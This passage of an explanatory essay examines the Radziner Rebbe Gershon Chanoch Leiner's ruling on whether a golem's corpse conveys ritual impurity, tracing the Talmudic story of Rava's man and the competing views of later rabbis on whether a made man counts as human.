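# The Radziner Rebbe on whether a golem's corpse conveys ritual impurity

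## Corpse impurity, Rava's man and the book Sidrei Taharot

In *Sidrei Taharot*, a commentary on the purity laws of the Mishnah, the Polish Hasidic rabbi Gershon Chanoch Leiner of Radzin (1839–1890) asked whether the corpse of a man made by mystical means would defile people as a human corpse does. He answered that the mute man made by the Talmudic sage Rava was only an animal in human form, but that a complete, speaking man made by someone free of sin would be human for every purpose of the law, including impurity.

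Later writers call such a being a golem. Whether its corpse conveys ritual impurity is a question of halakha, Jewish religious law. The question is based on old rules about the dead and on a story a few lines long in the Talmud, the rabbinic commentary on the Mishnah (a collection of laws from about 200 CE).

### How a corpse defiles

Tumah, or ritual impurity, is a legal status that bars a person or object from the Temple and from holy things such as sacrificial food. It is neither dirt nor sin, and people often contract it in ordinary life. Sefaria's *Tumah and Tahara / Ritual Impurity and Purity* lists semen, menstrual blood, dead animals and certain creeping creatures among its sources. A human corpse is the most severe source.

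Numbers 19 gives the biblical rules. Whoever touches a corpse is impure for seven days (19:11), and so is every person and object in a tent with one (19:14). In *The Laws of the Impurity Imparted by a Human Corpse*, Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, adds that carrying a corpse also makes a person impure. He argues from a lighter case to a graver one. An animal's carcass makes a person impure only until evening and does not affect someone who merely shares a roof with it, yet whoever carries it becomes impure (Leviticus 11:40). A human corpse is graver in both respects, so carrying one must also make a person impure, and for seven days, as touching it does.

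According to Maimonides, a person contracts "tent" (*ohel*) impurity by leaning over a corpse, lying beneath part of it, or being under the same roof. A fingertip or nose inside the doorway is enough to make the whole person impure. Even a needle can contract this impurity. The rabbis of the Sifrei, an early commentary on Numbers, describe it as "a new impurity" that Scripture teaches about the dead (Sefaria's *Sifrei Bamidbar.125.4* gives the Hebrew). Maimonides confines it to human corpses, so someone who shares a room with a dead ox but keeps away from it stays pure. He also dates the impurity from the moment the soul leaves the body, a test that is hard to apply to a creature that may never have had a human soul.

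Removing corpse impurity takes a week, with sprinklings on the third and seventh days of water containing the ash of a red heifer. Nevins (2025) notes in *Chukat 5785* that ordinary immersion alone is not enough. The ritual lapsed in antiquity, and most of the purity system lost its practical use when the Second Temple was destroyed. However, Leviticus 21 separately forbids the kohanim, the hereditary priests, to defile themselves for the dead, except for close relatives. Their descendants still keep this rule, which Nevins says means in everyday practice that a kohen stays out of a room where a body awaits burial.

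Abraham ben David of Posquières, a contemporary critic of Maimonides known as the Ra'avad, questioned the rule. He reasoned that all kohanim now have corpse impurity already, so further contact incurs no penalty. Maimonides disagreed, as did the Tosafot, the medieval French and German glosses on the Talmud. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *איסור טומאה לכהנים*, a study of the priestly prohibition, the ban covers only corpse impurity, so a kohen may handle a dead creeping creature. A kohen indoors with a golem's body would therefore have to leave if the body counted as a human corpse, but not if it counted as an animal's.

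### The word *adam*

Numbers 19:14 begins "This is the law: a man if he die in a tent", and the Hebrew for "man" is *adam*. The verse about touching a corpse uses the same word. Neither verse mentions the body's flesh, shape or origin. Whether a body defiles therefore depends on whether it was an *adam*, so applying the rule requires deciding who counts as human.

For almost every corpse, it is obvious whether it counts as *adam*, but one rabbinic ruling complicates equating the word with "human being". In the tractate Yevamot (61a), the second-century sage Rabbi Shimon bar Yochai rules that the graves of idolaters do not convey tent impurity. His proof is Ezekiel 34:31, where God tells Israel, "you are *adam*". According to All Daf's *Yevamos*, he reasons that the verse gives this name to Israel and the law of tent impurity uses the same name, so the law applies only to Israel's dead.

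Daf Notes' *daf yomi yevamos 61 highlights* (2007) summarises an objection that the Talmud's editors raise to Rabbi Shimon's rule. After the war against Midian, Moses ordered every soldier who had killed a person or touched a corpse to purify himself (Numbers 31:19), and the dead there were Midianites. The discussion ends with a narrower version of the rule, under which a non-Jew's corpse defiles by touch and by carrying, whether or not it also defiles people under the same roof. Maimonides adds that the Midian verse mentions touching but not a tent.

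Other sages of the Mishnah's period rejected even that, holding that a non-Jew's grave conveys tent impurity like any other. Medieval authorities split along the same line, as Dafyomi.co.il's *HALACHAH* records. Maimonides sided with Rabbi Shimon, while the Tosafot and Rabbi Asher ben Yechiel sided with his opponents. Under the sixteenth-century code *Shulchan Aruch*, kohanim should be strict and avoid walking over such graves. A story in the Jerusalem Talmud also poses a difficulty for the lenient view. The skull of Araunah the Jebusite, the former owner of the Temple site, was found beneath the altar and made all the priests impure, though none of them had touched it. The Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century authority, reconciled this with the lenient view. The priests had touched the altar, and he held that touching a cover counts as touching the body beneath it when less than a handbreadth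 separates them.

The rules sort bodies as follows.

| The body | Touch | Carrying | Shared roof | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Jew | defiles | defiles | defiles | seven days |
| A non-Jew | defiles | defiles | disputed: no for Maimonides, yes for the Tosafot | seven days |
| An animal's carcass | defiles | defiles | no effect | until evening |

A made man could in principle fall in any row. If Rabbi Shimon is right and the man does not count as a Jew, he might be human and yet his corpse would not defile under a roof. Leiner's conclusion excludes this case, because he holds that a complete made man has the standing of a true man in everything, including the quorum of ten for prayer (the minyan), which only Jews count toward.

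### Rava's man

The story comes from the tractate Sanhedrin (65b). It opens with a saying of Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, which Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) translates as "If the righteous wish, they can create a world." Rava cites Isaiah 59:2 as proof, where the prophet tells the people that their iniquities have separated them from God. Rava concludes that a person without sin, whom nothing separates from God, could create as God does.

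The passage then turns abruptly to Rava, who creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, another sage. Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, tells him what he is and orders him back to his dust. The story ends without Rabbi Zeira giving a reason for the order or anyone asking whether he was entitled to give it. Because the man returns to dust, he leaves no corpse for a priest to avoid, so Leiner had to imagine a created man who died and left a body.

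Rabbi Zeira's words before the order are hard to translate, and the translation determines whether he is complimenting the creature's maker or judging his work. The Aramaic, *min chavraya at*, literally means "you are from the companions". The Posen Library has "You were created by one of our colleagues", so that Rabbi Zeira recognises another sage's work. Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, renders it "You are artificial" in *Human Identity* (1977). He also translated much of Leiner's passage into English, and there the companions are magicians and the remark means that Rava's creature was no better than theirs.

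The relation between the saying and the story is just as open. The man can be read as Rava's proof that the righteous can create, or equally as evidence of how far Rava fell short, since making a man who cannot answer a question is much less than making a world. Leiner's conditional answer depends on the second reading.

The Talmud then describes two more sages, Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya, who studied the *Sefer Yetzirah* (the "Book of Creation") every Sabbath eve. A calf "would be created for them, and they would eat it." The book is an early mystical text that reduces reality to combinations of letters. The Talmud passage mentions it only in connection with the calf, but Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained that Rava made his man by the same method. Two pages later, the sage Abaye divides sorcery into what is punishable, what is prohibited but not punishable, and what is allowed,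 and he counts the making of the calf as allowed. Grossman (2024) quotes Abaye's ruling alongside the story of Rava in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*.

The story calls Rava's creation a *gavra*, the ordinary Aramaic word for a man, and never uses the word "golem". Grossman quotes it as "Rava created a man, a golem", but "a golem" is an explanatory phrase from the edition he uses, Adin Steinsaltz's, which distinguishes such additions from the Talmud's own words only by the weight of the type. Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* explains that "golem" appears once in the Bible, for unformed limbs, and that in the Talmud it means something unfinished or a mindless person. The oldest surviving accounts of making a being called a golem come from medieval commentaries on *Sefer Yetzirah*. In one, Eleazar of Worms tells the adept to take virgin soil from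 the mountains, mix it with living water, and recite the letter combinations limb by limb. Calling Rava's man a golem is convenient and by now universal, but it adds an idea of incompleteness that *gavra* does not have.

### A Talmud for the laws of purity

Gershon Chanoch Leiner was the first to be known as the Radziner Rebbe. His grandfather Mordechai Yosef Leiner had led the Hasidim of Izbica, and his father Yaakov succeeded him. Gershon Chanoch is remembered mostly for his campaign to restore *techelet*, the lost blue dye of the ritual fringes, which he believed came from the cuttlefish.

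Leiner had decided to write *Sidrei Taharot* earlier, at sixteen. Taharot, the last of the Mishnah's six orders, has twelve tractates on purity, and only one of them has a Babylonian Talmud. Leiner wanted to compile the missing discussion. He spent ten years searching both Talmuds and the other early rabbinic collections for every statement that bore on each paragraph of the Mishnah and arranging what he found beneath it.

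The first volume, on Kelim (the impurity of vessels), was published in Józefów in 1873 and looked like a volume of Talmud. Kedem Auctions' *Sidrei Taharot on Tractate Kelim* describes a page with the Mishnah in the centre, followed by the collected sources under the heading "Gemara" (the usual name for the Talmud's discussion). Leiner's short commentary is on one side, where Rashi usually appears, and his long one is on the other, in the place of the Tosafot. Some of the rabbis of Vilna published a protest because they feared that people would one day mistake the book for a real part of the Talmud, though they did not accuse Leiner of bad scholarship.

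But he had powerful supporters. Jewish Renewal Hasidus' *"Sidrei Taharot" Endorsements* collects letters from Yitzchak Elchanan Spektor of Kovno, Samson Raphael Hirsch of Frankfurt and others of similar rank. Joseph Saul Nathanson of Lvov wrote that he had once had the same idea, and that his ancestor the Maharal of Prague was said to have made a similar reconstruction, which a fire destroyed. Legend later credited the Maharal with creating the most famous golem.

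The passage about the made man is in the volume on Ohalot ("tents"), the tractate on corpse impurity. The volume was published at Piotrków in 1903, more than twelve years after Leiner's death. Every page has the title *Sefer Sidrei Taharot* at the top and a notice at the foot that the text is a compilation. Tiferet Auctions' *Sidrei Taharos* credits Leiner with the title and notice, as concessions to his critics. He may have planned them, but other people published the book. According to Kestenbaum's *Ohaloth [ritual impurity of corpses]* (2019), he had finished the work on the whole order, and the manuscripts on the remaining tractates were lost in the Holocaust.

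Rosenfeld and Grossman cite the same page of the Ohalot volume in different ways. Rosenfeld cites page "5a", as does an article in The Jewish Link (2025) that mentions the question without Leiner's answer. Grossman cites "p. 9". The two are plainly translating the same lines, since both include the remark about an animal, or beast, in human form. Traditional Hebrew books number each leaf and call its two sides *a* and *b*. The first four leaves make eight pages, so the front of the fifth leaf is page 9.

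The auction records for the Kelim volume support the conversion. Tiferet Auctions counts 272 leaves and notes that the printer skipped leaf 271. Kedem Auctions' page count jumps from 540 to 543, where leaf 271 would fall. The Radzin dynasty's book list, Izhbitza Radzin's *Seforim*, links to digital copies of both volumes.

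## Leiner's argument, step by step

Leiner makes a suggestion, finds that the Talmud's story seems to refute it, and then defends it by asking what kind of man Rava had made. The argument has five steps.

1. A made man's corpse should defile like any human corpse, because what the righteous make has the name "man".
2. But Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man. How could he do that to a man, and how did he know that this was not a deaf-mute?
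3. Only a maker free of all sin can make a complete man, and Rava was not free of all sin.
4. Rava's man lacked the power of speech itself. He was therefore an animal in human form, and Rabbi Zeira could lawfully kill him.
5. A complete made man would be human for impurity, for the minyan and for everything else.

Rosenfeld quotes more of Leiner's wording, but Grossman includes the Talmud's tradition about people who died without sin and identifies the source of Leiner's remark about deaf-mutes.

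### Why the corpse should defile

The law of corpse impurity applies to an *adam*, so Leiner first needs a reason to call a made man an *adam*. According to Grossman, he accepts an idea that Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718) had considered and then abandoned. Ashkenazi wrote a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question, on whether a made man could count toward a minyan. The Hebrew text, in Sefaria's *Chakham Tzvi*, draws on 2 Samuel 21:8, which mentions five sons of Michal, although her sister Merav bore them. The Talmud explains that Michal raised them, and that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. Ashkenazi suggested that what the righteous make is likewise their offspring, which would place a man made by a righteous Jew among the children of Israel.

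The analogy is loose because an orphan, unlike a figure made of dust, is already human before anyone adopts him. Adoption changes only whose child he is. Leiner's later steps help fill this gap by requiring the made man to be complete before he counts as anyone's human offspring.

Ashkenazi gave up the idea because of how the story ends. He writes that Rabbi Zeira killed the man, and reasons that Rabbi Zeira would not have removed someone who could serve as the tenth at prayer. Leiner is troubled by the killing itself. If a made man is a man, Rabbi Zeira had no right to order him back to dust. Leiner also asks what Rabbi Zeira knew. The creature had not answered him, but a deaf-mute might not have answered either, and killing a deaf-mute is murder, as Rosenfeld points out. Rabbi Zeira must therefore have recognised some difference between this creature and a silent human being.

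### A maker without sin

Leiner finds the difference in Rava's saying, just before the story, that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rashi's comment on the wish begins, in Rosenfeld's translation, "If the righteous wished to be free of all sin". On this reading, ordinary righteousness is not enough to create a world, since even the righteous have sins to give up. Leiner adds that this creative power includes the ability to make a true and complete man, indistinguishable from the man God created.

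Rosenfeld introduces the long quotation that follows with the words "Rashi continues", which wrongly attributes most of Leiner's argument to Rashi. Only the point about freedom from sin is Rashi's. Rashi's comment on "Rava created a man", which *Olam Hahalachah* (2025) quotes in Hebrew, is nine words long and explains only that Rava used the *Sefer Yetzirah*, from which the sages learned to combine the letters of a divine name. Rosenfeld's quotation includes the ruling on impurity, the minyan, and the remark "This seems to be the correct explanation of the incident", which sounds like a later writer settling a difficulty. Grossman translates some of the same sentences and credits them to Leiner.

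Leiner thought the condition could be met. He cites a Talmudic tradition (Bava Batra 17a) that four people died only because the serpent's counsel in Eden had made all humanity mortal, not because they had sinned. The tradition names Jacob's son Benjamin, Moses' father Amram, David's father Jesse and David's son Kilab. "Who do we have greater than Rava?" Leiner asks, and answers that even Rava had not reached their level.

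Leiner does not accuse Rava of any particular sin. He infers from the creature's silence that Rava fell short, then uses that shortcoming to explain the silence. This would be circular without another source connecting the two, so Leiner cites the *Sefer ha-Bahir*, a mystical work that began to circulate in the twelfth century. The Talmud places the saying and the story side by side without comment, but the Bahir retells them together and gives sin as the reason for the silence. In Rosenfeld's translation, the man did not answer, "and if not for 'your sins,' it would have answered."

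The Bahir passage comes closer to Leiner's thesis than any of his other proof texts. But the Bahir is a mystical work that appeared some eight centuries after Rava, and the lines Leiner cites concern only the man's silence. They do not establish that a silent creature is an animal or that anyone may kill it.

### The power of speech

Leiner turns to the creation of Adam in Genesis 2:7, where God breathes into the man's nostrils and he becomes "a living soul" (*nefesh chayah*). Genesis 1:24 uses the same Hebrew phrase for animals, but Onkelos, the standard Aramaic translation, renders it in Adam's case as "a speaking spirit". Leiner concludes that speech is the basis of man's completeness compared with all other creatures.

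Samuel Eidels (1555–1631), the Talmud commentator known as the Maharsha, had already explained the silence in a similar way. Grossman quotes his view that speech belongs to the higher soul, which Rava could not create, so the man had only the vital spirit that animals also have. Leiner adds that the failure was due to sin, so a better maker might succeed.

Leiner distinguishes the power of speech from the ability to use it, so that treating speech as the mark of a human being does not exclude people who do not speak. He argues that a deaf-mute has the power of speech and only his mouth prevents him from using it, whereas Rava's man had no such power.

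Leiner's wording, that the deaf-mute's "mouth hurts him", comes from a discussion of *chalitzah* in the tractate Yevamot (104b). *Chalitzah* is the ceremony that releases a childless widow from the duty to marry her husband's brother, and both of them must recite set words. Rava himself argues there that mute people have full understanding and that only their mouths are impaired.

The Talmud does not make the same claim about people who are both deaf and mute. Older halakha presumed that they lacked understanding, though Grossman notes that authorities have debated this since the nineteenth century. The presumption limited their legal capacity but did not make them less human. *A Made Man* (Biberfeld 2020) reports a remark by Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden (1697–1776) that deaf-mutes and minors are human even though they do not count toward a minyan. A deaf-mute's corpse therefore conveys the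 same impurity as any other person's.

### What Rabbi Zeira could have known

Leiner's distinction protects deaf-mutes, but it also weakens Rabbi Zeira's evidence, because an observer cannot tell whether someone lacks the power of speech or has it but cannot use it. In the Posen Library translation, Rabbi Zeira "spoke to him, but he did not answer." The Talmud does not say that he was unable to. Leiner writes that Rabbi Zeira "saw that it lacked the power of speech entirely", but he does not explain how anyone could see this in a single meeting. Perhaps Rabbi Zeira noticed other signs, since he did recognise the man as someone's creation, but the story does not mention any.

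Emden interpreted the silence differently. He noticed that the man had reached Rabbi Zeira when Rava sent him, which suggests that the man understood something. Emden concluded, in a passage that Grossman translates, that the man followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch and carry. This fits Leiner's view that the man was an animal.

Tzadok Hakohen of Lublin (1823–1900), whom Izhbitza Radzin lists as a follower of Leiner's grandfather, took the opposite view. He accepted the old belief that a child born deaf could not develop normal intelligence, but argued that Rava's man had come into being as an adult and so might have been fully intelligent even though he could neither hear nor speak. If Tzadok was right, silence is weaker evidence about the intelligence of a man who was made than of one who was born.

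One could also question whether a story like this can settle a point of law. It is twenty-three words long in Aramaic, as The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* notes, and a maxim in the Jerusalem Talmud warns against deriving law from *aggadah*, the rabbis' stories and lore. But rabbis often treat a sage's conduct as legal evidence, and Leiner assumes only that Rabbi Zeira did not commit murder.

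That is safer than Ashkenazi's assumption that Rabbi Zeira would have kept a man useful for prayer. Haim Yosef David Azulai (1724–1806) suggested that Rabbi Zeira may have destroyed the creature because he feared it would become dangerous, in which case he might have been willing to lose a tenth man for the minyan. But fear of future harm does not obviously entitle anyone to kill a human being who has done nothing yet, so Leiner's question would remain. Leiner's inference would fail if the law of murder excluded made men for some other reason, such as that they were never born, but he argues against that exemption.

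### The complete man

Even if Leiner is right about Rabbi Zeira, the story can support only his verdict that Rava's creature was not a man. His claim that a complete artificial man would be human depends on Rava's saying, on Rashi's condition and on the idea that what the righteous make is their offspring. It also requires him to read "righteous" more strictly than usual, because Rava was righteous by any ordinary standard.

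Leiner is emphatic that a complete man would have "the legal status of true man" for impurity and everything else, "and even as regards counting toward a minyan", in Rosenfeld's translation. The minyan is the harder test, because a child's corpse defiles but a child does not count toward the ten. Leiner reasons that it would be as though God had created the man, so being made instead of born would make no difference.

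The Talmud does not report that any of the four sinless people made a man, and Rava, who did make one, did not meet the condition. The ruling may therefore never apply to an actual corpse. Rabbis often use unlikely cases to find out what a legal category depends on, so this is no objection to the reasoning.

Leiner's argument does not settle the status of a speaking man made by a sinner. He expects a sinless maker to produce a speaking man and a sinful one to produce a mute, so he never has to consider this case. His argument from Genesis suggests that the man would be human, but the idea that the works of the righteous are their offspring does not support that conclusion.

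### A death in a room

Suppose a golem dies in a room where a kohen is sitting by the far wall and a metal bowl is on a shelf. A helper later carries the body out, and nobody else touches it. Numbers 19:14 mentions only a tent in its rule on corpse impurity, but the early rabbis extended the rule to anything that forms a covering. In Sefaria's *Sifrei Bamidbar*, Rabbi Isaac argues that any covering counts as a tent even for the impurity of a person with *tzara'at*, a biblical skin affliction, so it must also count for the more severe impurity of a corpse.

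| | If he was a complete man | If he was an animal in human form |
|---|---|---|
| The kohen by the wall | impure for seven days; must leave | stays pure; may remain |
| The bowl on the shelf | impure for seven days | stays pure |
| The helper who carries the body | impure for seven days | impure until evening |

If the corpse were human, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion, a nazirite (someone under a vow to avoid wine, haircuts and contact with the dead) would also have to shave and begin the vow again. Today, with the Temple gone, only the kohen would have to act.

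Leiner himself states very little of this. He says that a complete made man has a true man's status for impurity, and the results in that column follow from the ordinary law of the dead. All he says about Rava's man is that he was like an animal in human form and that killing him was permissible. It is easy to infer from this that the kohen may stay, since Leiner was asking whether such a body defiles as a human corpse does.

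The inference that the helper is impure until evening is less certain, because it assumes that a golem, which Leiner classes with the animals, leaves a carcass in the sense of Leviticus. Biberfeld reports that Isaiah Horowitz (c. 1565–1630), known as the Shelah, held that an animal made with the *Sefer Yetzirah* is not legally an animal and needs no ritual slaughter. If the same reasoning applies to impurity, the helper might not become impure at all.

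The kohen's case is also in some doubt because of a dispute in the Mishnah (Kilayim 8:5). The Mishnah classes the *adnei hasadeh*, which commentators describe as a humanlike wild creature, as an animal, but Rabbi Yose holds that its corpse defiles under a roof as a human corpse does. If his view extended to Rava's man, the kohen would have to leave in either case.

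## Other tests of whether a made man is human

Leiner reasons that Rabbi Zeira was allowed to destroy Rava's man only because the creature was not human. Well over a century earlier, Tzvi Ashkenazi had offered a different justification that did not involve speech. Other rabbis considered the man's soul, his understanding, his duty to keep the commandments or his supernatural origin. Several of them agree with Leiner about Rava's man, but few share his confidence that a better maker could produce a human being.

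### Birth from a human womb

Ashkenazi had a family reason to be curious about made men, since his ancestor Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm, had reportedly made one with the *Sefer Yetzirah*. In responsum 93, which Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) dates to 1712, he asks whether such a man could count toward the minyan, the ten needed for the prayers Kaddish and Kedushah. In Leviticus 22:32 God asks to be sanctified "within the children of Israel", so the ten must be Israel's children. A man without parents seems to fail this requirement. Ashkenazi tried to show that he could count as having parents by comparing him to an adopted orphan, a comparison Leiner later accepted.

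Ashkenazi drops the comparison because Rabbi Zeira would not have removed a possible tenth man. But if the creature was a man, Rabbi Zeira looks like a murderer, so Ashkenazi adds an exemption based on Genesis 9:6. Translators usually give the verse as "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." The Hebrew *ba-adam*, "by man", can also mean "in man" and can go with the words before it, giving "whoever sheds the blood of a man *in a man*." Rabbi Ishmael reads it this way in Sanhedrin (57b). He takes the man in a man to be a fetus, and concludes that the laws given to Noah, which bind all humanity, forbid killing one. Ashkenazi goes further, concluding that only killing someone who formed in a womb is murder. He concedes in passing that the verse has other interpretations.

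Leiner rejected this. As Grossman notes, Leiner could not find such a rule in the Talmud, the Midrash (the early rabbis' biblical commentary) or the medieval authorities, and neither could the contemporary rabbi Asher Weiss. Leiner also argued that, on Ashkenazi's reading, killing Adam would not have been murder, because Adam did not come from a womb. He thought this absurd, since God made Adam as the human being par excellence.

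Rabbi Ishmael's reading does not support the exemption much either. He uses the odd phrase to extend protection to the fetus, which does not require removing it from anyone else. The verse also belongs to the laws given to Noah, while the ban on murder that binds Jews rests on other verses.

Jewish Journal quotes Yosie Levine, Ashkenazi's biographer, who summarizes the responsum as ruling that no artificial life form counts as human "unless and until it issues from a human womb". This summary goes further than the text. Ashkenazi uses the womb only to clear Rabbi Zeira of murder, and then says that Rabbi Zeira still should not have removed a useful man. If the womb rule had shown that the creature was not human, Ashkenazi would not have needed the argument from usefulness. Grossman observes that Ashkenazi never explains why the creature cannot join the minyan. The reason might be that it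 is not a Jew, or that it is not human at all.

This matters for the corpse because someone whose killing is not murder could still be an *adam*, the word on which corpse impurity depends. In Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis, a made man could be an *adam* who did not form inside another *adam*. Numbers 19:14 sets no condition about origin, though a verse can require birth. Tzadok of Lublin disqualified a made animal from sacrifice because Leviticus 22:27 refers to an ox, sheep or goat that "is born". So if Ashkenazi was right about murder, Leiner's proof that Rava's man was an animal fails, and his opening suggestion that the corpse defiles might hold even for a mute man.

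The argument from usefulness also has problems, some of which come from a story Ashkenazi told his son, Jacob Emden. In the story, Elijah's creature kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the world. He tore the divine name from its forehead and it fell back to dust, but it scratched his face first. Tzadok, like Azulai, suspected that Rabbi Zeira had acted from a similar fear. He concluded that people should create such a being only for a particular need and return it to dust straight afterwards. He used the same idea to explain why Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya made their calf on the eve of the Sabbath, since a calf made earlier in the week would have grown dangerous by the time they wanted to eat it.

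If Rabbi Zeira was afraid, the orphan argument still stands. Rabbi Judah Leib Katz tried another proof. The Talmud reports that Rabbi Eliezer once freed a slave to complete a minyan, and Katz asked why Rabbi Eliezer had not made a man instead. Azulai replied, among other things, that making a man takes long preparation.

Ashkenazi's conclusion has nevertheless lasted. Biberfeld notes that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard commentary on the laws of daily life, refers to the responsum in its discussion of the minyan.

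### A soul from above

Grossman reports that Ashkenazi sought support in a later addendum from Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century kabbalist (a scholar of Jewish mysticism). Kabbalists distinguish several levels of the soul, called *nefesh*, *ruach* and *neshamah*. Cordovero thought it "preposterous" that a person could bring a soul down into a new creation, even with the power of the letters. He held that Rava's man had none of these levels, "but mere life". Cordovero adds that such a creature does not die as an animal does but returns to the earth it came from, so Rabbi Zeira's order was not murder.

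Cordovero therefore agrees with Leiner that Rava's man was not human, but he doesn't blame the maker's sins, because he thinks nobody could have done better. Eleazar of Worms, the medieval author of instructions for making a golem, had set a similar limit. Nevins (2019), in *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah*, reports that Eleazar thought only God could make a person with intelligence and speech. Eleazar found proof in a Yom Kippur hymn that ascribes knowledge and speech to "him who lives forever", though the poet probably did not mean this.

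Older texts can support either side. Genesis 12:5 mentions "the souls" that Abraham and Sarah "made" in Haran. In a midrash that Grossman quotes, Rabbi Elazar ben Zimra comments on this verse that all the people in the world together could not put a soul into a single gnat. Yet Nevins points out that one printed version of the *Sefer Yetzirah* cites the same verse to show that Abraham succeeded in creating. The Bahir also supports Leiner, because it blames sin for the creature's silence, which makes little sense if a sinless maker would have failed too.

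Under Cordovero's view, a made man's body would probably not defile as a human corpse does. Maimonides dates corpse impurity from the departure of the soul, and a creature with mere life has no human soul to lose. But nobody can observe a soul, and Cordovero reaches a verdict only by ruling out every made man in advance. His test would therefore not help a priest who didn't already know whether a body had been made.

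The Maharsha links the higher soul to speech, which an observer can at least check for. His comment on the story draws on Ecclesiastes 3:21, which asks whether the human spirit rises while the animal's goes down. Of the older views, his is the closest to Leiner's, but later readers disagree about how far it extends. Rosenfeld thinks the Maharsha might have accepted a golem that could speak, and Grossman agrees that he does not absolutely rule out a complete man. Azulai took him to mean that no human could make a creature with reason. If Azulai is right, it is a little odd that Rabbi Zeira tried to talk to the man, unless he had not yet realised that the man was artificial.

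### Understanding

Emden thought it was clear that Rava's man could not count toward a minyan, the question his father had raised. Deaf-mutes, the insane and minors do not count, although they have at least a little understanding, and Rava's man, whom Emden compared to a trained dog, had none.

Emden considered the objection that a man who could go on an errand could presumably hear, and that halakha treats someone who hears but cannot speak as fully competent. He answered that a creature able to hear would also have been able to speak, so the man must have been deaf. This is not very convincing, since the legal category he had just mentioned consists of people who can hear but not speak. Perhaps he assumed that a newly made body would have no injury to cause such a condition. Tzadok challenged this assumption.

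Emden concludes, in the Hebrew text that Nevins prints, that the creature was only "an animal in the form of a man", like the calf that the two sages made. Leiner, who was born more than sixty years after Emden died, uses almost the same words in his best-known phrase about Rava's man. Leiner adds the other half of the ruling, which covers the complete man.

Emden does not discuss that case. Rosenfeld infers that if Rava's man was excluded for lacking intelligence, an intelligent golem could join the minyan and would seem to be human. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because Emden also cites a kabbalistic work, *Chesed le-Avraham*, for the view that such a creature has only animal life, so that killing it is no offence. Someone who holds this view of every made man might apply it even to an intelligent one.

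Rashi, commenting on Genesis 2:7, says that God added both intelligence and speech to human life. It usually makes no difference which of the two a rabbi uses as the test of humanity, but it would for a made man who understood everything and could not speak. Emden's reasoning suggests that he would be human, and Leiner's that he would be an animal.

Nevins sees a danger in defining humanity by any ability, because some people will lack it. He also finds the womb test reductive, though it at least protects everyone born to a human mother. Leiner tries to avoid excluding deaf-mutes by crediting them with a power they cannot use. Nevins prefers to say that people who lack an ability still belong to a class of beings who have it. A lone golem belongs to no such class, unless the orphan argument gives him one.

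### Outside the commandments

Tzadok of Lublin recorded his view in a journal of ideas that came to him in dreams. He believed that Rava's man might have been fully intelligent, and he agreed that the man's silence pointed to a missing soul. But he denied that this made the man an animal. According to Grossman, Tzadok gave him the standing of a non-Jewish human being.

Tzadok based this on a kabbalistic doctrine that ranks the souls of non-Jews below those of Jews. He held that true speech comes from a holy soul that only Jews have. He likened the speech of other people to "the chirping of birds" and traced it to the forces of impurity. In his account, Rava's man had neither kind of speech, because he was made by holy means and so had no connection with those forces, but had not received a holy soul either. The Talmud's story does not require this doctrine, and a reader who rejects it has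 no reason to think that silence is a sign of a non-Jew.

Tzadok thought that even if Ashkenazi's orphan argument were right and the made man were a Jew, he would not count toward the minyan, because the commandments would not bind him. God addresses them to "the Children of Israel", and Tzadok did not think the phrase could include a being with no lasting soul to receive reward or punishment in the World to Come. Leiner must disagree, since he counts a complete made man toward the ten. Whether the commandments bind the made man makes no difference to whether his corpse defiles, because a small child's corpse defiles even though the commandments do not bind the child.

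If Tzadok was right about the man's status, the body would follow the rules for a non-Jew's corpse. Maimonides would then let a kohen across the room stay, but the Tosafot would not. Tzadok also needs the theory that Rabbi Zeira was afraid more than Azulai does, because on Tzadok's account Rabbi Zeira destroyed a human being.

### Neither man nor animal

Joseph Rosen (1858–1936), known by the title of his responsa, *Tzafnat Paneach*, refused to place a golem in any existing class. In Rosenfeld's translation, such a being "is not in the category of reality" and is "neither as man nor as animal". Rosen bases this on its supernatural origin. The letter combinations do not join its parts into what he calls a *harkavah mizgit*, or "harmonious construct", so it does not belong to any natural kind that the law recognises. He thinks this explains why Rabbi Zeira told the man to return to his dust.

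On this view, Leiner's question about murder does not arise, and even a golem that could speak would not count as human. Adam is a difficulty for this view too, since God formed him from dust and not through a natural process. Rosen could answer that God's creation established the natural kinds and that humans cannot add to them by using the letters. Leiner would reject that answer if the maker were sinless, because he thinks a man made by a sinless person would have the same standing as one made by God.

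Isaiah Horowitz, the Shelah, had used a similar idea to defend the sons of Jacob. Rabbinic tradition holds that Joseph accused his brothers of eating limbs from living animals and of sexual misconduct. Horowitz suggested that Joseph had misunderstood what he saw. In his reading, the brothers had used the *Sefer Yetzirah* to create the animals, and perhaps the woman involved, so they had done nothing wrong.

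*Darkhei Teshuvah*, a work on the dietary laws, applies this to whether people may eat an animal that a golem slaughters while others watch. It first argues, as Rosenfeld relates, that a golem is no worse than a deaf-mute, whose slaughter is valid under supervision. It then infers from Horowitz's story that he did not consider a made person to be a person in any respect, since the brothers could not have excused themselves by saying that the woman was a deaf-mute. The logic is sound, but it relies on a story that Horowitz told to defend the brothers' reputation.

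Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish, gave more weight to form. Biberfeld reports his view that an animal made with the *Sefer Yetzirah* might need ritual slaughter, because the Torah's rules about animals apply to anything with an animal's form. Karelitz did not apply this reasoning to Rava's man, though it would seem to make that man human. In a passage that Grossman translates, Karelitz writes that a being made this way has none of a Jew's rights and probably none of a human being's either.

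Apart from Leiner, these rabbis were writing about prayer, food or the soul, so most of the table's last column is inference.

| Test | Rava's man | A speaking made man | Corpse impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth (Ashkenazi) | killing him is not murder; humanity left open | the same (inferred) | undecided (inferred) |
| Soul (Cordovero) | mere life, not human | no maker could give him a soul | none of the human kind (inferred) |
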